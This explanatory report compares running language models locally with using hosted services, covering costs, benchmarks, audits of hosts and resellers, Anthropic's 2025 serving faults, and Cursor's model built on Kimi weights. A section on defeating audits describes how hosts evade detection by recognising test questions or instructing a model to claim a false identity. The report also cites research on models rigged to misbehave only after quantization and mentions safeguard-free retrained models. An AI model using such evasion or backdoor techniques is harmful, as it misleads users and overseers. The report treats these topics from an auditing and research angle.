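This example assumes that the laptop costs $2,500, lasts four years and draws 60 watts while generating text. It also assumes that electricity costs $0.18 per kilowatt-hour, the average US household price cited in *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (Glenn, 2026). The table compares the theoretical limit of 20 tokens per second with a more realistic speed of 11.

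| Use | Tokens in four years | Laptop, per million | Electricity, per million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour a day, 20 per second | 105 million | $23.76 | $0.15 | $23.91 |
| One hour a day, 11 per second | 58 million | $43.21 | $0.27 | $43.48 |
| Non-stop, 20 per second | 2.5 billion | $0.99 | $0.15 | $1.14 |
| Non-stop, 11 per second | 1.4 billion | $1.80 | $0.27 | $2.07 |

Hosts charge $0.50 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-27B, according to Artificial Analysis. At those prices, a laptop bought only to run the model would have to generate about 880 million tokens to pay for itself. Even at 20 tokens per second, that would take more than eight hours a day for four years.

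Counting input tokens makes the laptop more competitive, because its owner doesn't pay separately for each token it reads. With three input tokens for every output token, the hosted price comes to $4.50 per million output tokens, and the laptop breaks even at about five and a half hours of use a day. In Artificial Analysis' tests of agents, the model read 77 tokens for each one it wrote, and a task cost an average of $3.53, most of it for input. But a task that takes 29 minutes on a hosted service would take at least an hour and a half on the laptop.

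Most people who try a local model already own the computer, so the $2,500 is spent either way and running the model adds only the cost of electricity. Electricity costs $0.15 to $0.27 per million tokens, less than a tenth of the hosted price. Someone who uses the model for an hour a day saves about $75 a year.

The saving nearly disappears if a cheaper hosted model is good enough. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs $0.50 per million output tokens, which reduces the saving to about $9 a year. A laptop bought for the purpose would cost more per token than that, even if it ran non-stop for four years. Hosted Qwen3.8-27B is also expensive for its size, because the median open-weight model in its class costs $0.32 per million output tokens. In the earlier calculation, a host with 64 users per chip could serve a model this large for about $0.07 per million, so the hosted price of Qwen3.8-27B could fall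 substantially.

Someone choosing a new laptop should count only the extra cost of one that can run the weights. If the additional memory costs $400 (another assumption), it pays for itself against the $3.00 price after 140 million tokens, which takes about 80 minutes a day for four years at 20 tokens per second. If the price of memory doubles, so does the generation time needed.

Memory prices therefore matter more to someone buying a computer to run models than to someone who already has one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that sustained price increases could slow the move of larger models to personal devices. Graphics cards, which have their own fast memory, also sell for more than their list prices. Glenn found that Nvidia's RTX 5080, which has 16 GB of memory and a list price of $999.99, cost $1,300 in May 2026, but attributed the difference to the usual markup on popular cards. A host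 also pays more for memory, but it can spread the increase over many users.

### How far laptop models trail the best

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open-weight models that fit on a single top-end gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The smaller models matched what the best closed models had achieved 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Epoch AI cautions that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

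Epoch AI has published several newer estimates for open-weight models of any size, but none specifically for models that run on consumer hardware. A more recent comparison is Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 52 on the Intelligence Index as it stood in August 2026. That matched GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point behind an updated DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has about 60 times as many parameters. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, called Qwen3.8-27B "truly astonishing".

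Qwen's own comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about six months old, also looks good.

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Work on a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| Changes to existing software (SWE-bench Pro) | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 89.2 | 91.3 |
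| Very difficult questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 30.8 | 40.0 |

Qwen's large win over Opus on SWE-bench Pro is based on an unfair comparison. Qwen corrected faulty tasks in the test before running its own model, but used Anthropic's published score for Opus.

The gap is much larger on harder tests. Artificial Analysis has since replaced many of the tests in its index, and Qwen3.8-27B now scores 20. Kimi K3's lead over it grew from 5 points to 24, and Claude Opus 5.5 is 38 points ahead. The newer index gives more weight to long tasks in which an agent must plan and recover from its mistakes, and Qwen3.8-27B is weaker at these tasks than its older scores suggested.

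Qwen3.8-27B also does badly on unfamiliar work. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026) tested models on 152 tasks that involve examining or editing the weights of a small neural network, such as removing a hidden behaviour without damaging the rest of the network. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 37.6 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 7.5. Qwen3.8-27B was still the best of the four open-weight models tested, including the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small closed model, scored only slightly higher, at 8.9.

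A lag of six months to a year still seems right for familiar kinds of question. The lag is longer for long or unusual tasks, and no study has measured it well. Forecasts for consumer hardware are optimistic. Ahmad Osman predicted in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on a 32 GB gaming card by late 2027, but closed models will also have improved by then.

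### How much everyday use a local model can handle

Many requests don't need the best model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 local models, which they defined as having at most 20 billion active parameters, on about a million single questions. Half the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations and nearly all the rest from a collection of reasoning problems. The best local model from 2023 handled 23% of the questions, the best from 2024 handled 49%, and the best from 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, handled 71%.

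The study's headline figure is higher, at 88.7%, because the researchers counted a question as answered if any of the local models got it right. To match that, a user would need all the models and a way to know in advance which one to use for each question. The 71% for gpt-oss-120B is more realistic, but that model takes up about 60 GB at 4 bits, and the researchers ran it on an Apple desktop with 128 GB of memory. Qwen3-14B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, handled 60% of the questions, and Qwen3-4B just under 50%. Qwen3.8-27B is larger than either and came out more than 15 months later, so it would probably do better.

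For the chat questions, an AI judge compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and a tie counted as a success, so a local model could pass without matching the best closed models. The best single model passed on 89% of the chat questions but only 65% of the reasoning problems. Progress on the hardest problems was slow, and the local models of 2025 still failed on about 95% of the most difficult group.

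The main results exclude follow-up questions, prompts longer than 32,000 characters and chat in languages other than English. They also exclude tool use, although a smaller test of agents found similar patterns in efficiency. The study therefore supports using a local model for a good share of everyday questions, but provides little evidence about relying on one for a full day's work.

Running a model locally doesn't necessarily save energy. Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip, answering one request at a time, got 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as Apple's M4 Max did with the same models. Handling 64 requests at once multiplied the B200's figure by a further 11 to 20.

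In the researchers' simulation, software sent easy questions to small models on an Apple computer and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. When the software chose correctly 80% of the time, this reduced energy use by 64% and cost by 59% compared with sending everything to the large model. Most of the saving came from using smaller models rather than from running them locally. The cost figures use the prices hosts charge for the small models, so a user could get much the same saving without running anything at home.

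### A 390-fold saving on a database

Glenn, who works at the bank Capital One, describes a much larger saving. Companies increasingly use language models to search databases for things ordinary database software can't recognise, such as customer complaints about engine trouble. The charges add up because the model may have to read thousands of entries.

The study used SemBench, a set of 55 such searches through text, images and recordings. A small Google model, Gemma 4 E4B, ran on a 16 GB RTX 5080 card with Glenn's database program, BlendSQL. Five runs of the test cost $0.58. Other database programs that used Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Flash cost $226.64 on average, 390 times as much, and took almost four times as long.

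Much of the difference comes from the set-up:

- BlendSQL avoids a lot of unnecessary work. It sends duplicate entries to the model only once and can stop as soon as it has found enough matches. The same techniques would also reduce the bill for a hosted model.
- The card handled up to 64 requests at a time, so it got the savings from batching that a host normally gets. Someone having a single conversation wouldn't.
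- The $0.58 is the cost of renting the card at $0.18 an hour. Buying the card and a processor would have cost $1,467, more than six times the hosted bill. Purchase makes sense only for larger jobs, such as a second experiment that would have cost an estimated $2,988 with one of the hosted programs.

The local system equalled or beat the average hosted one on 57% of the searches, but it did worse more often than it did better. It did well on text and worse on images and sound. In a search for recordings of damaged cars, it rejected every recording and scored zero.

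Local models are still a strong choice for someone who has many short, similar texts to process and can check a sample of the results. A member of r/LocalLLaMA calculated that processing 8 billion tokens locally cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest host.

### Phones

Phones have much less memory than laptops. The iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB, so Qwen3.8-27B doesn't fit even at 4 bits. A 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 2 GB, and the phone's memory bandwidth of about 60 GB per second would limit it to at most 30 tokens per second. The phone's chip draws up to about 12 watts, enough to empty the battery in little more than an hour of continuous use.

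Apple designed its on-device model around these limits. The version it described in 2025 has about 3 billion parameters and stores most of them in 2 bits each. Apple quantized the model during training, as Moonshot did with K3. At 2 bits, 3 billion parameters take up 0.75 GB, which leaves room for other apps and allows up to 80 tokens per second.

Apple built the model for tasks such as summarising messages, pulling details out of a text and suggesting replies, and said it was not meant to be a chatbot with general knowledge. App developers can use it without paying per request, and it works without a connection. Harder requests go to larger models on servers in data centres, where Apple uses a separate design to protect privacy.

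### Why people run models themselves

Few people would buy a computer to run a model if cost were the only consideration. Lee and colleagues examined 134 discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, chosen from more than 52,000 posted between March 2023 and January 2025, and found that members cared a great deal about control. One complained that a host had changed its model without notice and broken their work. Another used a model in therapy and wanted patients' words to stay on a local machine. Members also liked being able to experiment without worrying about usage charges, even when they had spent a lot on hardware.

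Some members wanted models without safeguards. They used retrained versions to write horror stories and erotic role-play, which many hosted services refused to produce, and they objected to companies deciding what adults could read. Members tended to see little danger in this and argued that bad actors would exist anyway. But these models also help people who want to produce harassment or misinformation, and when a model runs on a user's own device, no host can see what they are doing or block their account.

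Many members still used hosted models. They found local software hard to install and keep working, and said open-weight models were worse in general ability and in languages other than English. Hosted models were also cheaper for very long texts. One member calculated that an Apple M4 computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself at OpenAI's prices. That is the same order of magnitude as the figures above, and some hosted models have since become cheaper.

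Lee and colleagues didn't measure how common each reason was, and forum members are keener on local models than most people are. The discussions also end three months before Qwen3-14B came out, but better models have removed only some of the complaints. A model on a laptop can now answer many everyday questions well, but the laptop's owner still has to install updates and notice when the answers are wrong.

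## Checking what a host runs: Moonshot's tests of companies serving its model

Someone who pays a host to run a model sees only the model's name, a price and the answers, and can't check which model file is loaded as they could on their own laptop. Most users of Kimi K3 are in this position because few can run it themselves. In October 2026, *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 hosts for K3, some of which charged less than $0.70 per million input tokens, compared with Moonshot's launch price of $3. Several hosts said they ran K3 in 4 bits, as Moonshot does, but at least one gave no number format. A host can cut its costs by quantizing a model further or by quietly using a smaller one, and it can also make the answers worse by accident.

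### What Moonshot's verifier measures

Moonshot began comparing hosts in 2025, after users complained about how its earlier K2 model made tool calls. A tool call is a message a model sends to make other software do something, such as run a search. The message has to follow a schema, which lists the fields it should contain. If a weather service requires a city and a date and the model leaves out the date, the call fails.

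Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and calculates two scores. Schema accuracy is the share of the host's tool calls that follow the schema. Trigger similarity shows whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service:

similarity = 2 × shared tool calls ÷ (host's tool calls + Moonshot's tool calls)

Even a perfect copy scores less than 100% on similarity, because software picks each token partly at random. When Moonshot compared its own service with itself, the average score was 84% for the September 2025 version of K2 and 76% for K2 Thinking, a reasoning model. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 80% for the first and 73% for the second. The table gives some of the schema accuracy results from November 15, 2025.

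| Host or program | K2 | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Groq | 100%, similarity too low | not listed |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1%, similarity too low |
| Nebius | 84.5%, similarity too low | not listed |
| vLLM (open-source program) | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang (open-source program) | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

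These differences matter a lot for agents, which may call tools dozens of times in one task. At an accuracy of 84.6%, an agent would get 20 calls in a row right less than 4% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Agents can often retry a failed call, but that takes time and uses more tokens.

A host could score low on similarity by calling tools too rarely or too often. Nebius's copy of K2 made 644 tool calls, about half of Moonshot's 1,274. Its similarity of 50.6% implies that only about 485 of those calls were on requests where Moonshot also called a tool, so it missed more than 60% of the calls it should have made. Chutes' copy of K2 Thinking called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 for Moonshot. It called a tool on nearly all the requests where Moonshot did, and on more than 1,700 others.

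### Why the hosts differed

Much of the spread probably came from software faults rather than cheating. vLLM and SGLang are free programs, so overcharging customers can't explain their scores on K2, which were about as bad as those of the worst hosts. Four hosts scored between 72% and 73% on K2, very close to SGLang's score, which suggests a shared fault. DeepInfra had a perfect score on one model but got about one call in eight wrong on the other.

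Moonshot's advice to hosts lists several likely causes. Some hosts ran outdated software. Others passed on earlier tool calls with labels in the wrong format, which led K2 to produce more faulty labels. Moonshot's own service had also generated such labels, but it corrected them automatically before they reached the model. Other hosts didn't know to do this.

Moonshot also recommends guided encoding, in which the software blocks any token that would break the schema. This makes tool calls more reliable, but 100% schema accuracy then does not prove that a host runs the original weights, because a badly damaged copy could still produce well-formed calls to the wrong tools. Groq's K2 had 100% schema accuracy but only 69.5% similarity.

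An engineer who ran K2 on vLLM at first got results far below Moonshot's. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises users to download copies of K2 with updated chat templates, the files that arrange a conversation into the format the model expects. A host could therefore have served the exact weights Moonshot published and still failed the test.

In April 2026, Moonshot released a broader version of the verifier with Kimi K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong settings caused a significant share of the odd test scores that users had reported. One such setting is temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. The new verifier first checks the settings, then tests mathematics, programming, tool calls, reading text in images and answering questions about pictures. The mathematics test requires long answers, which can reveal cache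 faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

Moonshot publishes K2.6 with its weights already quantized to 4 bits, according to its model card, *Kimi K2.6*, so a host's 4-bit copy can be what Moonshot intended. The host departs from the original only if it converts the weights again or reduces the precision of other parts, such as the cache.

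Moonshot has promised a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix faults before release. It competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard, so it has an interest in the result. Outsiders can check some of its work because it published the test program and half of the 4,000 requests, but hosts can use those requests to prepare for the test.

### Model equality testing

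A more general method works for any model and any set of prompts, as long as the tester has a copy to compare with. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a standard one in statistics: given two samples, decide whether they come from the same distribution. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy, collects several answers to each, and measures how similar the answers are:

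distance = similarity within the reference sample + similarity within the host's sample − 2 × similarity between the two samples

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. In an invented example with 50-token answers, two reference answers to the same prompt match at 12 positions on average, two of the host's answers at 16, and a reference answer and a host answer at 11. The distance is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third, or 12 + 16 − 22 = 6. If the same model had written all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

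To find out whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester mixes all the answers, divides them at random into two groups and calculates the distance between the groups. The tester repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 1% of these random divisions give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the host's copy behaves differently.

Gao and colleagues first tested the method on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, it detected quantization and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-written) in a median of 77.4% of trials. It almost always detected a swap to an unrelated model but was less reliable when the substitute was another Llama model.

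In summer 2024 they tested 31 services from nine companies, covering four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each service with the 32-bit and 16-bit weights, and failed it only if it differed from both. Eleven services failed. Perplexity failed on all four models, Amazon on three, Groq on two, and Fireworks and Replicate on one each. No audit cost more than $1.

The test can't show why a service differs. Some of Perplexity's answers were about as far from the original Llama 3 8B's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. But Perplexity may have run the right weights with settings that made its answers less varied, which is how they look in the published examples. The distance between two services only moderately predicted the gap in their programming scores, so a service that differs isn't necessarily worse. Liang co-founded Together, which passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclosed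 the connection and wrote that Together didn't see the results before publication.

These results are out of date, because hosts and their software have changed a great deal since 2024, but newer audits find the same kind of problem. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared six other hosts of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own service. They sent 12 prompts about 50 times each and counted how often each token came first in the answers. All six hosts differed from DeepSeek's service, which matched when compared with itself. The researchers work for Tencent, which has invested in DeepSeek and competes with several of these hosts in cloud computing.

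The differences had little visible effect on a set of graduate-level science questions. One host, DigitalOcean, gave especially erratic answers, and its success rate on command-line tasks fell from 83% for those requiring the least output to 14% for those requiring the most. Long tasks give a faulty copy of the model more chances to go wrong, but they are also harder for a copy that works correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a link between the erratic answers and the falling success rate as a possibility to investigate.

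### Resellers of closed models

The same approach can be used to check resellers of closed models, with the maker's own service as the reference. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one account. They trained software to recognise each model by features of its answers, such as the number of reasoning steps and whether the result was correct. The software identified 97% of answers from OpenAI's own service as GPT-5. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%.

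Lin and colleagues also compared the gateways' bills with their published prices. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten bills matched, but one gateway charged 7.6% more and another 62.8% more. A customer can detect such overcharges with simple arithmetic, without knowing anything about the model.

Tests of unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs", gave similar results. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that 11 of 24 failed an identity check and three more deviated substantially from the official model. Two services sold as GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3, which are cheaper open-weight models. This resemblance is much stronger evidence of deception than a small statistical difference, because a software fault is unlikely to make GPT-5 answer like either of them. Selling one model as another also differs from openly sending certain requests to another model, which some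 providers' rules allow.

### What defeats an audit

A determined host can avoid detection. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried out several ways of doing so:

- A host can quantize the model. Software trained to tell 8-bit copies from the originals by their text was right about half the time, no better than guessing.
- It can mix models. When a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit copy, model equality testing flagged the service hardly more often than it would flag an honest one.
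- It can recognise the test. If the questions are public, the host can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one.
- It can tell the model what to say. An instruction to claim to be Llama was often enough to make other models do so, which makes asking a model for its name a poor test.

Newer tests are designed to look more like normal use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one that sends ordinary requests and checks where the host's answers rank among many from a reference copy of the model. This makes the test harder, but not impossible, for a host to recognise.

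Honest hosts can also fail such tests. Cai and colleagues ran a model on several hosts and on the researchers' own computers, set always to choose the most likely token, which should remove all randomness. Across 100 prompts, the answers never matched exactly. Different chips and programs round numbers differently, and one changed token affects everything after it.

Output probabilities make small changes to the weights easier to detect, but the host decides whether to reveal them. Cai and colleagues consider only a hardware-based method robust against a dishonest host. Some recent chips can run a model in a protected area and issue a signed record of which software and weights they loaded. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, using this method reduced output by less than 3%. But the host has to agree to use it, and customers need to know the correct fingerprint of the weights and trust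 the chipmaker.

### The faults that degraded Claude in 2025

Claude customers can compare a reseller's version of the model with Anthropic's, but they have no independent copy to check Anthropic's version against. This became a problem in August and September 2025, when many users complained that Claude had got worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic attributed the decline to three overlapping faults in its serving system.

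The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on August 5 and affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. The second fault, on servers with Google's TPUs, sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third came from a bug in the compiler, which translates the model's program into instructions for the TPUs. The bug caused a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens to occasionally leave out the most likely one.

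Users could easily notice some of these faults, such as a Thai word in an English answer or broken code. The first fault was harder to recognise but could persist, because the system tended to keep sending a conversation to the same server. One person might get bad answers all afternoon while another had no trouble using the same model for a similar question. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

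They could prove much less, because a saved conversation shows only that Claude gave a bad answer, and a model that is working properly sometimes does that too. A customer who had kept a large sample of answers from July could have used model equality testing to look for a change. But the first fault affected less than 20% of requests even in its worst hour, and Cai and colleagues found that the test stopped working at 20%. The comparison is rough, since a wrongly configured server may change answers more than quantization does.

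Some users suspected that Anthropic was weakening the model to save money when demand was high. Anthropic denied ever doing so and gave a detailed, plausible explanation, but no customer could check it.

Only Anthropic could find the causes, and it took weeks to do so. Its regular tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules protected customers but slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different chips, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

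K2's users had better options than Claude's customers because an outside engineer could run the weights, compare the results with Moonshot's and change one component at a time until the results improved. But someone who buys K2 from a host can't see that host's compiler, just as Claude's customers can't see Anthropic's. An organisation that hosts K2 itself can see every component, but it also has to find the faults on its own.

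Downloaded files need checking too. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) studies quantized models that are in public collections but don't work at all. It also cites earlier research showing that an attacker can prepare a model to misbehave only after it is quantized, so the original can pass a safety test that the smaller copy would fail.

### What each access mode lets users inspect

Besides the text of an answer, a user might want to see the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens, its activations (the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text) or its weights.

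| Access mode | Output probabilities | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed and hosted | Sometimes, for a few tokens | No | No |
| Open-weight on someone else's service | Depends on the host | Rarely | Public, but not the running copy |
| Open-weight on servers the user controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight on a personal device | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually quantized |

The second column depends on company policy as much as on whether the weights are public. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon's service for open-weight models returned none.

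Researchers can use a model's word probabilities to answer questions that its text leaves open. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model can tell that a camper without a pillow could fill a sweater with leaves but not with water. The model's answer may be "clothes", which is sensible but doesn't settle the question. With the probabilities, the researcher can check directly whether "leaves" is more likely than "water". Asking the model for these probabilities is no substitute, because it has no direct access to them.

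The example comes from a March 2026 paper by Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They argue, for three reasons, that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that aims to draw lasting conclusions about language models.

First, the model may change. Between March and June 2023, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%. Companies also withdraw old models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them. Second, a hosted product may add hidden instructions, filters or web search to the language model, so a researcher can't tell which part produced a result. Third, researchers can't see information such as the model's probabilities and activations.

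Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are enough for measuring what a model does and comparing it with others. Closed models would be suitable only if their makers guaranteed fixed versions and, for comparisons, let researchers separate the model from the rest of the product. To find out how a model works internally, researchers need at least the weights, and sometimes also the training data.

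Michaelov and colleagues argue that even if the best models are closed, reported performance alone is not a good reason to choose one, because a high score is hard to interpret when the model behind it may change or have help from other software. This goes too far for research on the limits of what AI can do, which has to include the strongest systems. But the researchers do accept closed models for showing that something is possible, and for producing results that others can check independently, such as a mathematical proof, whose validity doesn't depend on which model wrote it. They also accept them for studying how AI affects people, since most people use closed products.

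Another objection is that open-weight models take money and expertise to run. Michaelov and colleagues answer that free software has made running them easier, that hosts are cheap, and that publicly funded services in the United States and Europe give researchers access to the models' activations. They also write that using commercial hosts solves the problem of models changing version. The audits contradict this, because a host can serve a different version from the one it names. Researchers who use a host should at least record the host's name, the date and the settings, and compare the hosted model with a reference copy if they can.

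Many researchers have not followed this advice. Glenn looked at eight earlier studies of language models in databases and found that only six of the 21 models they tested were open-weight.

A researcher who has a model's weights but not its training data usually can't rule out that the data included the answers to a test. A few developers, including those of OLMo, Pythia and SmolLM, also publish their training data and code, but their models are less capable than the leading open-weight ones.

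Weights are also very hard to interpret. They are unlabeled numbers, and a single fact or behavior may depend on millions of them. Even the small networks in Moreira and Lumburovska's benchmark are hard for the best AI models to examine and edit. Someone who has the weights can measure everything the model computes, but may not be able to explain why it gave a particular answer.

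## Changing a model: Cursor's coding model built on Kimi weights

People can change a model's weights without understanding them, because training adjusts them automatically. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a programming model called Composer 2. Users soon found that Cursor had built it from Kimi K2.5, one of Moonshot's open-weight models, and both companies confirmed this. Cursor could not have done this with a closed model such as Claude.

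### What Cursor reused and what it added

Kimi K2.5 is a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Cursor chose it over DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-5 for its overall strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Kimi did best on a test of programming knowledge, while DeepSeek did best at keeping track of a file through many edits and at predicting the text of Cursor's private code. Cursor ignored scores on agent tasks because later training can change them drastically.

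Cursor then trained all of Kimi's weights further, in two phases. The first was continued pre-training on a large collection of text, mostly code. To see whether this was worthwhile, the team gave copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pre-training and then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also ended up better at programming tasks.

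The second phase was reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. The model tried each task several times, and training made the choices behind its better attempts more likely. The team also rewarded good coding style and penalised faults such as leaving to-do list items unfinished. The team sometimes had to add rewards during training because the model had picked up bad habits, such as writing long reasoning in code comments.

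| Test, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 25.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 14.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 8.6 |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and came close to GPT-5.4 (63.9). But Cursor wrote this test using its own engineers' sessions and trained Composer 2 with the same tools that the test uses, so part of the 25-point gain probably comes from learning to work in Cursor's editor. The gains on the two public tests are also smaller if measured from Moonshot's own scores for Kimi K2.5. Moonshot reported 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would make the gain only 0.7 points, and 50.8 on Terminal-Bench, which would make it 10.9.

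In Cursor's tests, both Composer 2's average attempt and its best of several attempts improved during reinforcement learning. This suggests that the model can solve some problems that it could not solve before this phase. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, but in that case the best attempt should hardly have improved.

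### How much of Composer 2 is Kimi

Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, confirms that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5 and added continued pre-training and "high-compute" reinforcement learning. The statement includes no percentages, so the compute split comes only from Cursor.

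A quarter probably understates what Cursor saved. If the figure counts only Kimi's final training run, it leaves out Moonshot's earlier experiments, which probably cost several times as much. Compute is also a poor measure of how much each company contributed to the model's ability. Before Cursor did any training, Kimi K2.5 could already solve more than a third of the CursorBench tasks.

In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5. This time it named Kimi K2.5 as the base in its announcement and said it had started from the same version of the weights as before. Cursor said its own share of the compute was 85%, The Decoder reported. If Cursor calculated this share the same way for both models, it used almost twice as much of its own compute for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

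Cursor had a business reason to want its own model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* points out that Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI but also depends on their models, which limits how far it can lower its prices. Cursor's own model, Composer 2, cost $0.50 per million input tokens at launch, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6.

### How the origin came to light

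Users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor to explain them. Moonshot responded on March 20 by congratulating Cursor, and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the host Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's technical report also names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* summarises that report for Cursor's customers.

Moonshot had therefore authorised the use, but customers had to learn of it from outsiders. A changed model can have a new name, and its answers may give few clues to its origin. The licence determines whether its developer has to credit the original. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. The Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that adapted and renamed models are much harder to trace than foreign equipment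 in a telephone network.

### Changing the instructions

Few organisations need to go as far as Cursor did. The simplest change is to the prompt and settings. Users can change these in all four access modes, although some hosts offer fewer settings. They need clear instructions and some test cases to check whether the instructions help. They keep the prompt and can try it on another model, though it may not work as well there.

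*Retrieve, Match, Escalate* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study by the delivery company DoorDash, shows how much this can achieve. DoorDash has to decide whether products listed by different shops are the same, so that it can show customers one entry for each. The study describes a three-stage system for doing this. A search finds 20 possible matches for a product. A small model with 150 million parameters then scores each pair and settles the clear cases. The uncertain pairs go to an agent, which looks at the pictures and can search the web. For example, two shops' listings for a six-quart Dutch oven looked almost identical, but a search for the barcode showed that one pot was stainless steel and the other enamelled cast iron.

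DoorDash first used GPT-5.4 as the agent, then replaced it with Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion active parameters that DoorDash runs on its own servers.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | Relative cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, self-hosted | 98% | 88% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4, through OpenAI | 98% | 92% | about 7 |

Precision is the share of the agent's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of real matches that it finds. Out of 1,000 real matches, Qwen would miss 120 and GPT-5.4 would miss 80. DoorDash accepted Qwen's additional misses in return for the lower cost.

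Wang and colleagues adapted Qwen without fine-tuning, by adding a few instructions to the prompt they had written for GPT-5.4. One instruction was to treat an empty search result as inconclusive rather than as a sign that a barcode was fake. It alone raised recall by three percentage points for goods sold by weight. They also limited the agent to four rounds of searching, because further rounds mostly returned information the agent already had.

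They did train the small model that handles the clear cases, replacing 40,000 human-labelled examples with 5.3 million pairs on which two larger models had independently agreed. Both versions of the agent come after this stage, so the small model doesn't explain their difference in cost.

Part of the sevenfold saving comes from DoorDash replacing OpenAI's web search with a cheaper tool of its own, and the study doesn't separate this from the effect of switching to open weights. GPT-5.4 with the cheaper search tool would have been a better comparison. The study also reports costs in relative terms, so outsiders can't check what they include. DoorDash does avoid the cost of idle chips, a common objection to self-hosting, by shutting the servers down when there is no work. They take one to three minutes to start again.

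### Fine-tuning through a maker's service

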